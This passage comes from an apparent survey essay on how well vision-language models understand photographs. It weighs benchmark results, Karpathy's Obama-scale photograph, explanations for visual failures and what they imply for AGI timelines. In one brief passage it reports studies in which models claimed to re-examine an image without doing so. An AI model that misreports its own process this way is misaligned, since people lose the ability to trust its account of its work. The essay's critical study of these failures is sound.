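The programs often failed on realistic textures, and the models did not detect the errors. A tool can make up for a model's weak vision only if the model can detect the tool's mistakes. In a picture of a hedge maze, one program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and joined two openings that were not connected. The model inspected the route and wrongly reported that it never crossed a hedge.

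A model also has to detect when it needs the tool. Vo and colleagues found that models used the available tools too little on altered pictures, and attribute this to overconfidence. For example, a model with high confidence that a puma has four legs may answer without zooming in to count them.

The scores with tools are the better guide to whether a system can do a job, and Fable 5's rise from 3.5% to 50.6% is too large to ignore. The scores without tools are more useful for judging what the model itself takes from a picture.

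### Progress between models

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 40.1 on KidVis, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 67.3. In those 15 months, the gap between OpenAI's models and the children fell from 55 points to 28.

Wang and colleagues argue that making models larger does not improve this kind of vision. Their evidence comes from open models. For example, a version of Qwen3-VL with 30 billion parameters scored 36.3, while one with 8 billion scored 38.6. A two-point difference is weak support for such a general claim. On BabyVision, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's score rose from 13.1% with 8 billion parameters to 22.2% with 235 billion, so size does seem to help, though slowly.

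HumanSightBench allows a more recent comparison between two OpenAI models, again using pass@3.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Following lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Recognising characters | 484 | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Reading text content | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |
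| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 37.2% | 65.6% |

The selection of questions may exaggerate these gains. Su and colleagues removed questions that certain models answered correctly, but they do not name those models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them and GPT-6 Astra was not, the screening would have put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. This may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored nine points below GLM-5.3 Flash on HumanSightBench, despite doing best in Mehta and colleagues' tests of professional documents.

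Selection is less likely to explain why some abilities improved so much more than others. GPT-6 Astra now solves most of the questions about shapes and charts that remained after the screening, but it still fails almost three quarters of the counting questions even with three tries at each.

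## Understanding what is going on in a photograph

In August 2010, the White House photographer Pete Souza took a picture of Marvin Nicholson, an aide to Barack Obama, weighing himself in a locker room in Texas. Obama has put his toe on the scale, Nicholson hasn't noticed, and the people behind them are amused. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, used this picture to argue that machines were very far from understanding a scene. He tried to list the many inferences a person makes in about half a second before laughing at it.

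Some of the figures are reflections in mirrors, so the picture contains fewer people than it seems to. The scale takes up a few white pixels that blend into the background, and viewers recognise it mainly from Nicholson's pose and knowing how people weigh themselves. They also have to see that Obama's foot is on top of the scale in three dimensions, not just near it in the picture.

The next step is physics. A scale measures the total downward force on it, whatever the source. If a man of mass m stands on it and someone else presses down with a force F, it shows

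m + F/g,

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A push of 50 newtons would make an 80-kilogram man appear to weigh about 85 kilograms.

Understanding the photograph also requires inferring what the people are thinking. The foot is outside Nicholson's field of view, and he probably can't feel such a light push. People tend to be self-conscious about their weight, so the number will confuse him in a moment. The others can see the foot, and they are laughing because they know he doesn't know about it. The scene is funnier because presidents rarely do this sort of thing.

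In 2012, the standard tests of computer vision required a system to choose one label for a whole picture or draw boxes around objects. Karpathy doubted that more data and better training methods would enable such systems to understand the joke. He thought the right training data would be as hard to obtain as the right algorithm, and that machines might need bodies and years of experience in the world. On his website, he recommends the essay to "those who like to think that AI is anywhere close".

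If a current model could explain why the photograph is funny, that would be weak evidence that it understands the scene. Karpathy's step-by-step explanation has been online since 2012, and *Revisiting Karpathy's “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024) reprinted the picture with a caption that explains the joke, saying that Obama "jokingly puts his toe on the scale". A model trained on either page could explain the picture from memory. Better tests would use new photographs, or altered versions of this one in which the usual explanation is wrong.

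### What a list of objects leaves out

The inferences in Karpathy's list belong to several layers of scene understanding. For each layer, the table gives a change that would make a different answer correct.

| Layer | In the photograph | An alteration that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | People, mirrors and a scale | A low step replaces the scale |
| Attributes, and what they belong to | Each suit and each face belongs to a particular man | Two men exchange jackets |
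| Relations | Obama's foot is on the scale | His foot is on the floor beside it |
| Events | A man is weighing himself | The man is stepping over the scale |
| Physical consequences | The scale shows too much | Obama's foot hovers just above it |
| Intentions and social meaning | Obama is playing a trick that the others can see | Nicholson is watching the foot in a mirror |

The layers depend on each other. If Obama's foot is on the floor, the scale's reading is correct and nobody has a reason to laugh. A system that misses a few pixels around the shoe will get the joke wrong, however much it has learned about people.

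Listing the objects in a photograph is only the first step in understanding it. "Dog, man, street" describes a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog equally well. To tell them apart, a system has to record who does what, for instance as chase(dog, man) or chase(man, dog). Attributes raise the same difficulty, which researchers call binding. A red cup on a blue table has the same objects and colours as a blue cup on a red table, but the colours belong to different objects.

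The number of scenes that fit one list grows quickly with the number of people on it. In a photograph of five people, each could be looking at any of the other four or at none of them. That allows 5⁵ = 3,125 patterns of glances, and a joke like Obama's may depend on which pattern is correct.

Current vision-language models name the objects in ordinary scenes very reliably, and at least one leading system is good at keeping track of which object is where. The evidence is less favourable for objects that don't belong in the scene and for objects' states. Much of the evidence on physical and social inference comes from text or from tests of a single step.

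### Testing who does what to whom

Before researchers could test whether systems recognized relations in photographs, they needed photographs with the relations labelled. In 2016, Ranjay Krishna, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs in which crowdworkers had marked objects, attributes and relations, such as a man wearing a hat. Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning used these annotations to generate questions for their 2019 benchmark GQA. Visual Commonsense Reasoning, from the same year, tested a higher level of understanding using stills from films. A system had to choose the right explanation of what someone was doing and then the right reason for believing it. These questions were easy for people but hard for the systems of the time.

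A system can often answer a question about a single picture correctly without using the picture, because the typical answer is often correct. Asked what the man on the wave is standing on, it can answer "surfboard." To prevent this, Tristan Thrush and colleagues in 2022 introduced Winoground, which applies the idea of Winograd schemas to pictures. Each item has two pictures and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order.

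Let s(c, i) be the score a model gives to the match between caption c and picture i, where c₀ belongs to i₀ and c₁ to i₁. The model passes the text test if it prefers the right caption for each picture:

s(c₀, i₀) > s(c₁, i₀)  and  s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₀, i₁)

It passes the image test if it prefers the right picture for each caption:

s(c₀, i₀) > s(c₀, i₁)  and  s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₁, i₀)

Random scores would pass each test 25% of the time. The group score requires passing both, which happens only if the two correct matches have the two highest of the four scores. Six pairs are equally likely to be the highest, so random scores would pass both tests about 17% of the time. People solved most of the items, but none of the models tested in 2022 did much better than chance.

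The way developers trained many of these models helps to explain the result. CLIP, for example, learned to pick the caption that belonged to a picture out of a large batch. For a picture x and captions c₁ to c_N, the probability it assigns to caption cₖ is

exp(f(x, cₖ)) / [exp(f(x, c₁)) + … + exp(f(x, c_N))],

where f is the score that training adjusts. If the correct caption is "a dog chasing a man" and the others are about bridges and pizza, the words "dog" and "man" are enough to find it. The batch would seldom contain "a man chasing a dog", so training put little pressure on the network to represent the difference.

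A vision-language model has a better chance, because it usually receives separate vectors for the patches of the picture and reads the caption as a sequence. In the room test by Cao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra Pro noticed swapped objects almost as often as people did, so it does more than list what is in a room. But swapping furniture tests whether a system can tell where each object is, and recognizing an event such as chasing also requires it to judge direction and movement from a still picture.

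### Objects in the wrong place

Context helps people recognise things. A blurred shape on a desk is probably a mouse, and the same shape on a beach is probably a stone. An observer who combines the view of an object with expectations from the rest of the scene would use the rule

odds after looking = odds from the scene alone × strength of the visual evidence.

Suppose the odds that a photograph of an office contains a train are 1 to 1,000. If a blurred region is 100 times more likely to look the way it does when a train is there than when one isn't, the odds rise to only 1 to 10, and "no train" is still the sensible answer. If the view is clearer and that ratio is 100,000, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of a train. Errors in unusual scenes are therefore a sign of poor understanding only when the object is easy to see.

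*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors by GPT-5. In a picture of an office, it found the computer mouse but missed a prominent train. In a picture of a baseball field, it reported a ball that was not there.

To measure the effect, they took 50 easy yes-or-no questions from an older benchmark, POPE, and changed only the object in each question. For a photo of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", and the correct answer to both was yes. For a photo of a field with a cow, a question about a truck became one about a sheep, and the correct answer to both was no. GPT-5 got every original question right but only about 60% of the new ones, where guessing would get 50%.

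Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain this drop because the pictures were the same. But the objects were different, and one picture can contain a large bat in the foreground and a tiny vehicle behind a fence. The test also had only 50 questions, so the margin of error spans about 46% to 74%.

The larger benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions and allows a fairer comparison. The table shows how often two models found objects of similar size in the two benchmarks.

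| Size of the object | GPT-5, POPE | GPT-5, ORIC-Bench | Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | Qwen3-VL-8B, ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 67.9% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Medium | 88.5% | 71.7% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Large | 94.3% | 84.3% | 96.4% | 85.2% |

When size is roughly equal, the loss is between 10 and 17 points, far less than the 40 points in the small study. Even this smaller loss may overstate the effect of context, because objects that don't fit a scene may more often be partly hidden or at its edge.

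To choose objects for ORIC-Bench, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of the larger things in each picture, without the picture, and had it predict whether each of the smaller things would be there too. They kept the objects that it wrongly expected to be absent. If GPT-5 had relied on the same expectations when it looked at the pictures, it would have missed nearly all of these objects. It found 71% of them, so what it saw usually outweighed its expectations.

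After reinforcement learning on 600 questions of this type, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected 89.8% of the absent objects, up from 84.7%, but the share of surprising objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. The training apparently made the model more cautious about reporting absent objects without making it much better at detecting surprising ones. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step did not help.

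In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a different method to find difficult objects in everyday photographs and street scenes from driving datasets. CLIP and another network, BLIP-2, scored how well each object's name matched the picture it was in, and the object counted as hard if both scores were low. Many of these objects have little to do with the main subject of the picture, and others have an unusual form.

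GPT-4o correctly answered 92.0% of yes-or-no questions about ordinary objects, 73.4% about objects that one of the networks had flagged, and 65.1% about objects that both had flagged. After correcting for guessing, its score fell from about 84% on ordinary objects to 30% on those that both networks had flagged. The Gemini model's score fell by a similar amount. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that uses CLIP as its image encoder, found only 41.5% of the hard objects that were present.

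The questions were selected because older networks failed them. Using different networks to select them made little difference to the scores, so the results don't depend on a peculiarity of CLIP. But a network can also give an object a low score because the object is small, dark or half hidden. The benchmark shows that models often miss things that aren't the subject of a picture, but it can't separate the effect of context from that of visibility.

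Chain of thought raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard objects from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary ones from 92.0% to 78.1%. None of the models Lin and colleagues compared is among today's leaders.

Neither benchmark shows how much people's accuracy would drop on the same questions under the same conditions. People are also slower or less accurate when an object appears in an unexpected setting, so people and machines may share part of the loss. For a driver, however, the gap between unexpected and ordinary objects matters more than its cause. A stop sign in a worker's hands, for example, is easy to miss because stop signs are usually on posts.

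### Open doors and full buckets

A correct list of objects and relations can still leave out the fact that matters most. The cat can get out only if the door is open, and the stove is unsafe to touch if it is on. Researchers call conditions like being open or being on object states.

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests models with 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos. The two frames are often very similar except for the state of one object, such as a door that is slightly open in one and fully open in the other. A model has to give five answers for each pair. It chooses the right description for each picture and the right picture for each description, as in Winoground's two tests, and then picks the change from one picture to the other from four options.

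| | Right description for both pictures | Right picture for both descriptions | Right change | All five answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.5% | 45.1% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 31.2% | 36.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 18.3% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 5.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

The last column looks worse than the others partly because one wrong answer out of five counts as a failure. The first column is more informative, since GPT-4o scored not far above chance there and Qwen scored below chance.

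A model that gives both pictures in a pair the same description gets exactly one right, so it can score below chance on pairs. GPT-4o chose the right description for 64.1% of single pictures but for both pictures in only 32.7% of pairs, so it must have given both the same description in about 63% of pairs, including many in which the difference was small. GPT-4o gave all five correct answers for 15.8% of pairs when the two states differed clearly and 3.2% when they differed slightly.

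Such errors could mean that a model doesn't detect the difference, or that it detects it but is biased towards one answer. To find out which, Ukai and colleagues compared the probabilities behind the answers. Suppose a model answers "open" for both pictures but gives "open" a probability of 90% for the first and 60% for the second. If it had to use each description once, it would assign them correctly. With this rule, the share of pairs with two correct descriptions rose to 73.8%. They conclude that the model usually retains the difference until its last layer.

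That conclusion is too strong. When each description must be used exactly once, there are only two ways to assign them, so guessing succeeds half the time. A score of 73.8% therefore corresponds to telling the pictures apart in about 48% of pairs. The model did have information that it failed to use, as with the rotated objects described earlier, but in about half the pairs there is no sign that it could distinguish the two states.

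Large-scale training made only a small difference. After Ukai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on data from a collection of 13 million generated descriptions, the share of pairs with five correct answers rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. All the models compared date from early 2025 or before, and the paper compares their results with chance but not with human performance. Some of the descriptions may be hard for anyone to apply to a single frame, since how far a door must open to be "fully" open is partly subjective.

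### What happens next, and why it is funny

Karpathy wondered how anyone would gather data on how a scale works. Much of it turned out to be available as text. Language models are trained on many explanations of scales, levers and falling objects, so a model that recognises the situation in a photograph can often apply what it learned from them. The difficulty is then extracting the facts from the photograph.

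Predicting what will happen next in a photograph can depend on a small visual judgement. A block with evenly distributed weight falls off a table when more than half of its length is over the edge. A model can learn this rule from any physics textbook, but to apply it to a photograph, it has to tell whether 45% or 55% of the block sticks out. In the vision tests from late 2024, leading models were much worse than people at comparing lengths. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also had trouble inferring hidden blocks in a stack, which is necessary for predicting whether the stack will fall. A model that knows the physics may therefore still make wrong predictions about photographs because it measures poorly.

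Models have partly solved social inference in text, but a photograph adds a similar visual step. Leading models now often pass tests based on short stories about false beliefs, where the text states who left the room and when. In Souza's photograph, a viewer has to work out from the direction Nicholson is facing that he can't see Obama's foot.

The bias towards the camera's view that Wang, Li and colleagues found could cause errors here. The foot on the scale is visible in the photograph, so a model with this bias might treat it as visible to Nicholson too, and would then need another explanation for the laughter. Their test used strings of characters rather than people in a room, so it suggests where errors in social scenes might occur but doesn't show how common they are.

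Humour depends on all the layers at once, but the best-known test of it uses cartoons. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep* (2022) compares how people and language models explain captions from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon contest. In one cartoon, children walk on the walls and ceiling of a school while a teacher complains that pupils used to respect the law of gravity. The joke replaces the school's rules with a law that nobody can choose to break. GPT-4 worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, so its results measure how well it understood the jokes but not how well it could read the images.

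Three people compared each pair of explanations, and they did not have to agree. In 8 of 130 cases, all three preferred GPT-4's explanation to the human one. Because this was unusual, the researchers examined the cases individually, and they disagreed with some of the verdicts. For the cartoon about gravity, GPT-4 began well but then said that children's respect for gravity probably depends on how their teacher was trained. The researchers suspected that the three judges had only skimmed the end of a long explanation.

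A fluent account of why people in a photograph are laughing can also contain a mistake that shows the model has misunderstood the scene, and a reader who already gets the joke may not notice. Short questions about altered pictures are harder to answer correctly without understanding the scene. For example, if the famous photograph of Obama with his foot on a scale is altered so that his foot is on the floor, a model's answer that the scale still shows too much describes the original photograph.

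## Why pictures are harder than text for present systems

A vision-language model uses an image encoder and a connecting layer to convert a photograph's pixels into vectors for the language model. Text needs neither step, and its tokens are already words or pieces of words that a writer chose. Researchers broadly agree that models lose or fail to use visual information, but they disagree about where this happens. Some blame the encoder or its connection to the language model. Others blame a tendency to reduce shapes to words, the lack of a step for re-examining the picture, or training that seldom rewards attention to visual detail.

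### Detail lost in the image encoder

An encoder that cuts a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels produces 4,096 patches. Many models then merge each block of two by two patches to save computation, which leaves 1,024 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A detail 10 pixels across takes up less than a tenth of a token's area and shares one vector with its surroundings. If software has shrunk the photograph from 4,000 pixels on each side to 1,024, that detail was almost 40 pixels across in the original.

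Doubling the resolution, the obvious remedy, produces four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs for attention to compare. It may also be unnecessary, because a token's vector often has thousands of entries and could in principle store most of what is in its square of the image. How much it does store depends on how developers trained the encoder.

CLIP and similar encoders learned by matching pictures with captions, a method called contrastive training. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right caption. If recognising a dog and a beach is enough to raise p to 99% for "a dog on a beach", the loss is only 0.01, so also recording which way the dog faces or how many shells lie around it would barely reduce the loss. Captions rarely mention such details, because people usually write them for readers who can see the picture.

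*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) provided the best-known evidence for this explanation. The researchers looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP represented almost identically, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (the maximum is 1). They kept the pairs that DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions, represented as clearly different, with a similarity below 0.6. They then wrote simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both pictures, and all except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

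Larger CLIP-type networks did better on only two of nine kinds of visual difference, and higher resolution hardly helped. One network scored 37.8% with pictures 224 pixels wide and 37.0% with pictures 384 pixels wide. These comparisons used only 15 pairs for each kind of difference, and the original 150 pairs were ones that CLIP had trouble with. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built ActiveVision, models have since largely saturated this test but still fail on ActiveVision. The same weakness in CLIP is probably not the cause of those failures.

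Higher resolution can help models read small print, but it can also make a large, faint shape harder to find. *SemVink* (2025) found that models could recognise content hidden in optical illusions when the pictures were shrunk, but not at full size, where background detail drew most of the attention.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured what a pretrained encoder adds by having models predict the same text alongside the real picture, the picture cut into squares and shuffled, and a plain grey picture. The gain from the shuffled picture to the real one measures how much a model uses the arrangement of the parts, including for reading. On documents, a small model with a pretrained encoder gained 0.70 nats (a unit of prediction error), so the real picture roughly doubled the probability of the correct next token compared with the shuffled one. The same model without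 an encoder, working directly from pixels, gained 0.06 nats, which raised that probability by about 6%. Smaller patches did not help a similar model without an encoder.

The encoder supplies far more information about layout than a small model learns without an encoder, though it may still supply too little. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that encoders capture the arrangement of objects poorly, which lowered models' scores on spatial questions. The language model can make up for some of the encoder's weaknesses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted attention inside the encoder so that each vector carried less information about the rest of the picture, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

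### The connection between vision and language

In the usual design, developers train the encoder and the language model separately, then train a connecting layer, or adapter, on pictures paired with text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this produces a general translation or only teaches the model the pairs it has seen. They removed a few everyday things, such as pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes, from the paired training data. The encoder could still classify pictures of them, and the language model had learned the words. But the joined 7-billion-parameter model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. For a much smaller model, the scores were 1.2% and 84.0%.

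Their explanation is that vision and language organise concepts differently, which they call representational misalignment. Suppose that in the encoder's vectors, "zebra" is the sum of "horse" and "stripes". A linear adapter T preserves sums, so

T(v_zebra) = T(v_horse) + T(v_stripes).

If the language model's vector for "zebra" is not the sum of its vectors for "horse" and "stripes", no linear adapter can translate all three correctly.

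Gideoni and colleagues found many such mismatches. Two city photographs had a similarity of 0.96, but the similarity of their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building at night, was 0.44. Two pictures of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (0.97) but unrelated image vectors (−0.06). The researchers expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because it comes from what pictures and captions each contain.

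The experiment with concepts missing from the training data is weaker evidence against present systems than it first appears. Given a picture of a pizza, the model described a large, round pie with a crust, which counted as a failure although it conveyed much of the content. The model also called an umbrella a colourful kite, which is a real mistake. More importantly, most of the failure disappeared with the full training data, and large developers' collections are unlikely to lack common objects such as pizza. The result is more relevant to things that rarely appear with a description, such as a five-legged puma.

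Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 models that differed only in their encoders. Models whose encoders matched the language model more closely tended to do better on Winoground, the altered pictures of animals and two other tests of known visual failures, but not on two tests of reasoning. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that repairing the mismatch reduces failures.

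Probes provide more direct evidence that models fail to use information they have. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that a surface's slant could be read almost perfectly after the encoder's first layer, and located the failure where vision meets language. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) studied six visual tasks on which models often performed at chance. Probes could recover the answers about as well from every layer of the model as from the encoder alone. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the vectors. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well models could outline objects and found a less even pattern. Visual information built up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply.

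In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for the point at which models go wrong about altered pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the altered versions. In 49.8% of the cases where the small model gave the usual number instead of the true one, and 62.5% of such cases for a larger model, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%.

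A probe may succeed even if the model has not counted anything. In this set of pictures, altered birds have three legs and altered mammals have five, so a probe could get the number right by detecting a bird and some sign of editing. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a related warning that probes can overstate how much a model takes from a picture unless researchers also test the probes without the picture.

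Interventions avoid some of this doubt. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's deeper layers often attend to the right part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting those parts improved accuracy in four model families without further training, so at least some of the errors occurred because the models did not use information available to them. However, the part of the picture that contains the evidence does not always determine the answer. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the tokens with the most influence often lie outside the object in question.

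Training on pictures and text together from the start has so far shown no clear visual advantage, though it should help if the trouble comes from joining two finished networks. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that, among models trained from scratch, those with and without a separate encoder performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) found that mixing in pictures early preserved performance on text, while adding them to an already trained language model gave better results on vision. This advantage on vision shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, so quadrupling the size would halve it.

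However, models without a separate encoder can catch up with those that have one. On documents, Ge and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information in three large families of such models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 in recent models with encoders.

### Turning shapes into words

BabyVision (Chen et al.) argues that models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever language cannot express, a problem it calls the verbalization bottleneck. For example, the translation preserves "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an outline or the point where two lines cross.

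The main evidence that models translate pictures into words is their written reasoning, such as the attempt to match puzzle pieces by their "shoulders" and "necks". But written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites research showing that models often leave out the cues that influenced them, especially cues from images. The models' design doesn't force them to translate either, because the language model receives the picture as vectors and can draw on them again for every token it writes.

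*VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested the idea more directly by asking models to find corresponding things in different pictures. They did much better with things that have names than with things that don't, although probes found enough information for the task in both cases. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes removed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better and made them rely less on labels. Reducing shapes to words therefore seems to be a learned behavior that training can change.

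If reasoning in words is the problem, models should do better when they can reason with images, such as by drawing a route through a maze. Chen and colleagues' trial with image generators gives little support for this idea so far. The best generator solved 6.7% of the tasks that involved tracking lines and paths. But drawing a correct route also requires seeing where the walls are, so a generator with weak vision would fail even if words were the main obstacle for other models.

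### Looking only once

People move their eyes to check a guess or find the next part of a line. Zhang and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which radiologists had never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed. A typical vision-language model encodes the picture once and works from the same vectors throughout. Its attention can move from one vector to another as it reasons, which allows a kind of second look. Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision to test whether models use it.

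Longer reasoning hardly helped on ActiveVision. Spending 31 times as much per question did not make Claude Fable 5 more accurate. Longer reasoning would help if models used the extra steps to look at the picture again, but *A Heart Means Recursion* cites a study in which models claimed to re-examine an image without doing so. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) suggests that some failures of visual reasoning occur because models draw conclusions from a brief look at the image and then rely on language.

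ActiveVision can't separate this explanation from the verbalization bottleneck, because its designers chose pictures that are hard to put into words. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 distances between them (20 × 19 / 2), too many for a short description. A model that looked repeatedly but translated everything into words would fail too. The early errors in following lines also fit this explanation poorly, because they came before a model would have needed to look back often.

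The natural remedy is to let the model crop and enlarge part of the picture, but this gives it both a second look and more tokens for the same area. In the 1,024-pixel example, a square of 256 by 256 pixels gets 64 tokens. If the model crops that square and enlarges it to the full size, the square gets 1,024 tokens, 16 times as many. To separate the two effects, researchers could encode the whole picture at the higher resolution from the start, or let the model look again without enlarging anything.

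Looking at an image repeatedly is not enough. When given tools on ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 each inspected images almost 20 times per question, but Fable 5 did much better at following lines. The difference must come from something else, such as how well they wrote code or interpreted what they saw.

### What training rewards

A model trained to predict text gains little from using a picture if it can predict most of the text without it. Ge and colleagues saw this in a small model without an encoder. As its training grew from 1 billion to 40 billion tokens, its prediction error on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats. Replacing the picture with a grey one never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so the model had improved almost entirely by learning how documents are usually worded. With a pretrained encoder, the picture accounted for much more of the model's success. The weak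 training signal for using pictures may therefore matter most before a model has learned to extract anything useful from them.

Benchmarks can also reward answers that do not depend on detail. Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures in steps until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. On RePOPE, a version of the yes-or-no POPE test, about half of the answers never changed, and over 90% of these were correct. Answering "no" whenever the object can't be seen would explain this more simply than the models hardly needing the pictures. A model that does this will keep all its correct answers about absent objects, however blurred the picture gets.

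*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) proposes training models to reverse their answers when a change to the picture reverses the correct answer. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on pairs of normal and altered pictures, its accuracy on the examples they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. But part of the gain could come from a shortcut. If most edits add one leg, a model can learn to answer with one more than the usual number.

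Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 new visual puzzles. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score for completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score for tracking lines and paths went from 10.8% to 9.6%, a change small enough to be noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which is of little use for following a line. The model may also have solved too few tracking puzzles during training to learn from them, since it was rewarded only for correct answers.

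More training data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Ge and colleagues doubled the document text in a small model's training data, but the model did not use layout more. The large models without encoders did learn to use layout, but they differ from the small model in several ways, including the amount of training data and the use of an already trained language model.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

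*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA and Qwen on questions about attributes such as an object's colour, material or shape. It used probes to estimate how many errors came from information the encoder had lost and how many from information the model had but failed to use. It attributes 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's to unused information, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% that allow for imperfect probes. The encoder is therefore not the main source of errors on these simple attributes.

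That conclusion does not extend to every visual task. The probes of rotated objects described earlier recovered little about exact angles, so the encoder probably discards useful detail in that task. But *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which probed 14 encoders, warns that recovering little information from averaged vectors does not prove that it is absent.

It is much harder to say why models fail to use information they have. Teaching a model a name for an unfamiliar shape helps it match that shape, as the verbalization bottleneck predicts. But learning the name also gives the model practice at connecting pictures with text, which should help if that connection is the problem. Similarly, leaving pizza out of the paired data both weakens the connection and reduces the amount of training data. Direct training on a visual task often helps, as nearly every explanation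 predicts.

These explanations may describe the same failure at different stages. Training on captions could teach a model to use mainly the parts of a picture that correspond to common words. Researchers would then see a weak connection in a probing study and excessive reliance on words in the model's reasoning. Testing this requires access to a model's internal vectors, so most of the evidence comes from small, openly available models. Outside researchers cannot test GPT-6 Astra this way, and its failures at counting may have a different cause.

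## What the gaps imply for the timing of general intelligence

The argument that machines' trouble with text and photographs puts general intelligence far off has three premises:

- General intelligence requires understanding connected text and scenes as well as people do.
- Present systems do not understand them that well.
- Present methods will not close the gap soon.

Even if all of these are true, AGI could still be near because someone might soon find a better method, so the argument also depends on the assumption that nobody will.

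One copy of Marcus's Scientific American article of June 6, 2022 calls human-level AI "light-years away", while the version on the magazine's website says "likely decades away". The summary of an audio edition from October 2022 also says "decades", so the wording had probably changed by then. Only the later wording is a forecast, and taken literally, it implies that AGI is unlikely before 2042.

Much of Marcus's evidence was about pictures. When DeepMind's Gato system captioned a photograph of a baseball pitcher, two of its top three captions mentioned players who were not in the picture. An image generator drew astronauts riding horses when Google researchers asked it for a horse riding an astronaut. But his main complaint was that AI was unreliable and coped badly with unusual circumstances. By that standard, a system could understand nearly every article and video and still fall short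 because of rare but serious mistakes.

### Does general intelligence need sight?

AGI clearly needs to understand text, since almost any list of cognitive tasks depends on language. It is less clear that AGI needs sight. People who are blind from birth can't interpret photographs, yet they have general intelligence. Their example shows that general intelligence doesn't require sight, but it doesn't prove that a machine could manage with text alone, because blind people also learn about space through touch and movement, which a language model can't do. Definitions of AGI require a machine to match people across a range of tasks, so whether AGI must be able to see depends on which tasks are included.

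Early descriptions of general intelligence assumed that it would include physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Researchers then encountered Moravec's paradox, a 1988 observation that machines tend to have trouble with what people find easy and less trouble with what people find hard. Computers could do complex mathematics, but most robots could not fold laundry.

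As robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed the definition of AGI to what a person can do at a computer. More recently, according to Science News, some have narrowed it again to the economically valuable part of that work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", so a system could in principle qualify while failing at jobs that depend on sight.

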